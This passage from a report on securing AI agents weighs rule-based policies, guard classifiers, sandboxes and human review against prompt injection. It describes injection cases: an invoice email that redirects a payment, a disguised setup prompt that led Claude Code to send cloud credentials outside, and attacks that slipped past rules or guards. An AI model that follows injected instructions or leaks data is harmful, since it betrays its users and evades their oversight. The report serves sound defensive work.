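Dang's method needs records from runs that contain no attack, since the machine would otherwise learn the attack as normal behaviour. The method also needs stable tools and tasks, because a machine built from last month's runs may block a legitimate new step until someone updates it. It is therefore much better suited to expense claims or payroll than to a coding agent that takes a different route through every task.

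Writing the rules by hand takes work too. *Bounded Agents* (2026) specifies them for a banking agent with 13 tools. The developer has to sort the tools into six classes of action, then write five rules about pairs of actions, three about longer sequences and five about resources. In an analysis of 400 attack tools from Agent Security Bench, every attack would succeed without rules, 80% succeeded with a partial set and 15% succeeded with the complete set.

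The attacks that survived the complete set used tools for exporting data that had been mislabelled as tools that write data. With the right labels, a rule against reading private data and then sending it outside would have blocked them. *Agenra* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own system, whose core checks come with mathematical proofs. The developer must still describe each tool's effects correctly, say which sources are trusted, and control who can issue approvals. The system can't enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy.

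Fixed rules also can't capture some harms. *Sapien* (2026) analysed 949 AgentDojo attacks, assuming that a hijacked agent would make any sequence of calls the policy allowed. Rules that took earlier steps into account blocked 93.2–95.2% of the attacks, while a plain list of allowed tools blocked 82.7–86.8%. About 82% of the remaining attacks depended on meaning, usually because the harm was in text the agent wrote, such as the body of an email to a permitted address.

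A guard classifier could help with those remaining attacks because it can evaluate what the email says. This supports Yang's argument that fixed rules are precise on the threats they were written for but have a limit that adding more rules can't remove.

### Is catching 95% of attacks a failing grade?

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, objects to vendors who advertise guards that catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". He later applied the same judgement to 99%, because he expects an attacker to find whatever gap remains. If a guard misses 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about an even chance of getting through within 14 attempts. Persistent attackers lower any classifier's detection rate, and Anthropic reports a similar effect for a model's own resistance to prompt injection. About 0.1% of attacks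 on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on the first attempt, and 5–6% succeeded after 100.

Anthropic replies that any probabilistic defence will miss something and that a classifier is one layer among several. It describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. Anthropic also argues that developers should compare the classifier with human review as it happens in practice, which stopped far fewer dangerous commands in the section 7 study.

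Willison and Anthropic partly agree. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day. He separates accidents, such as deleting the wrong files, from prompt injection, which worries him more. Anthropic seems to accept part of his argument. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the company responded to Rehberger's attack by describing auto mode as a convenience feature and naming isolation and network limits as the real boundary.

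Anthropic's argument is strongest for accidents and overeager actions. In these cases nobody is searching for the classifier's weak points, so a guard that catches 83% of such actions in testing prevents roughly the same share in use, as long as they resemble the test cases. The argument also holds for low-stakes work that a developer can undo, such as edits to a project under version control. Turning off an imperfect guard would only make this work more dangerous.

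Willison's argument holds when an attacker can try repeatedly and one success does serious damage. An agent faces this risk if it reads email from strangers and can access customer records or a bank account. Comparing the guard with human review is less useful here, because a guard can be much better than an inattentive person and still let the attacker through. That comparison also leaves out another option, which is for the developer to remove some of the agent's access.

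### What permissions, sandboxes and human review add

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents an attacker from using the agent to steal data. For example, a research agent with no private data can read the whole web without this risk, and an agent that summarises medical records can work without internet access.

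The invoice assistant needs to read suppliers' emails and make payments, so the firm can't remove either ability, but it can restrict how they combine. Willison describes a pattern, from a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Here, the plan could be to take the amount from the email and the account number from the supplier list. The small print could then no longer change the account, though a false invoice could still change the amount.

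A sandbox works even when the user has given the harmful instruction. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup but told it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Its actions matched the user's request, so a guard that compares the two would not have flagged them. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network and file access could have stopped the attack.

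Strict limits can also reduce interruptions. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could work freely inside it. But sandboxes can fail too. The Cowork leak went through an address that the sandbox correctly allowed, and some early versions of Claude Code ran commands from a project's settings file before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic found that standard isolation software held up well and that the failures were in parts it had built itself.

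Developers can combine the two approaches. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open or delete a file, so it checks what a script does, however harmless its name or description. A language model judges the requests that may be dangerous. Only 36 of 340 attacks succeeded, and the checks had almost no effect on ordinary tasks. System calls give better evidence of what a script does, but not always of why it does it. In one group of attacks, the model had too little context to judge whether a change to a startup file was safe, and 5 of 20 attacks succeeded.

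A person can find out things that nobody has recorded, such as whether a colleague still needs a file. But people make mistakes even with better information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested an approval screen designed to show the consequences of an action. People approved 22 of 80 violations that had built up over several steps when they had this screen, and 29 of 80 when they didn't.

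Human review is therefore most useful for a small number of serious actions, and only if the reviewer has the time and means to check the facts. For the Harlow Print payment, the screen should show both account numbers and where each one came from. The reviewer should then phone the supplier on the number already on file, not the one in the email.
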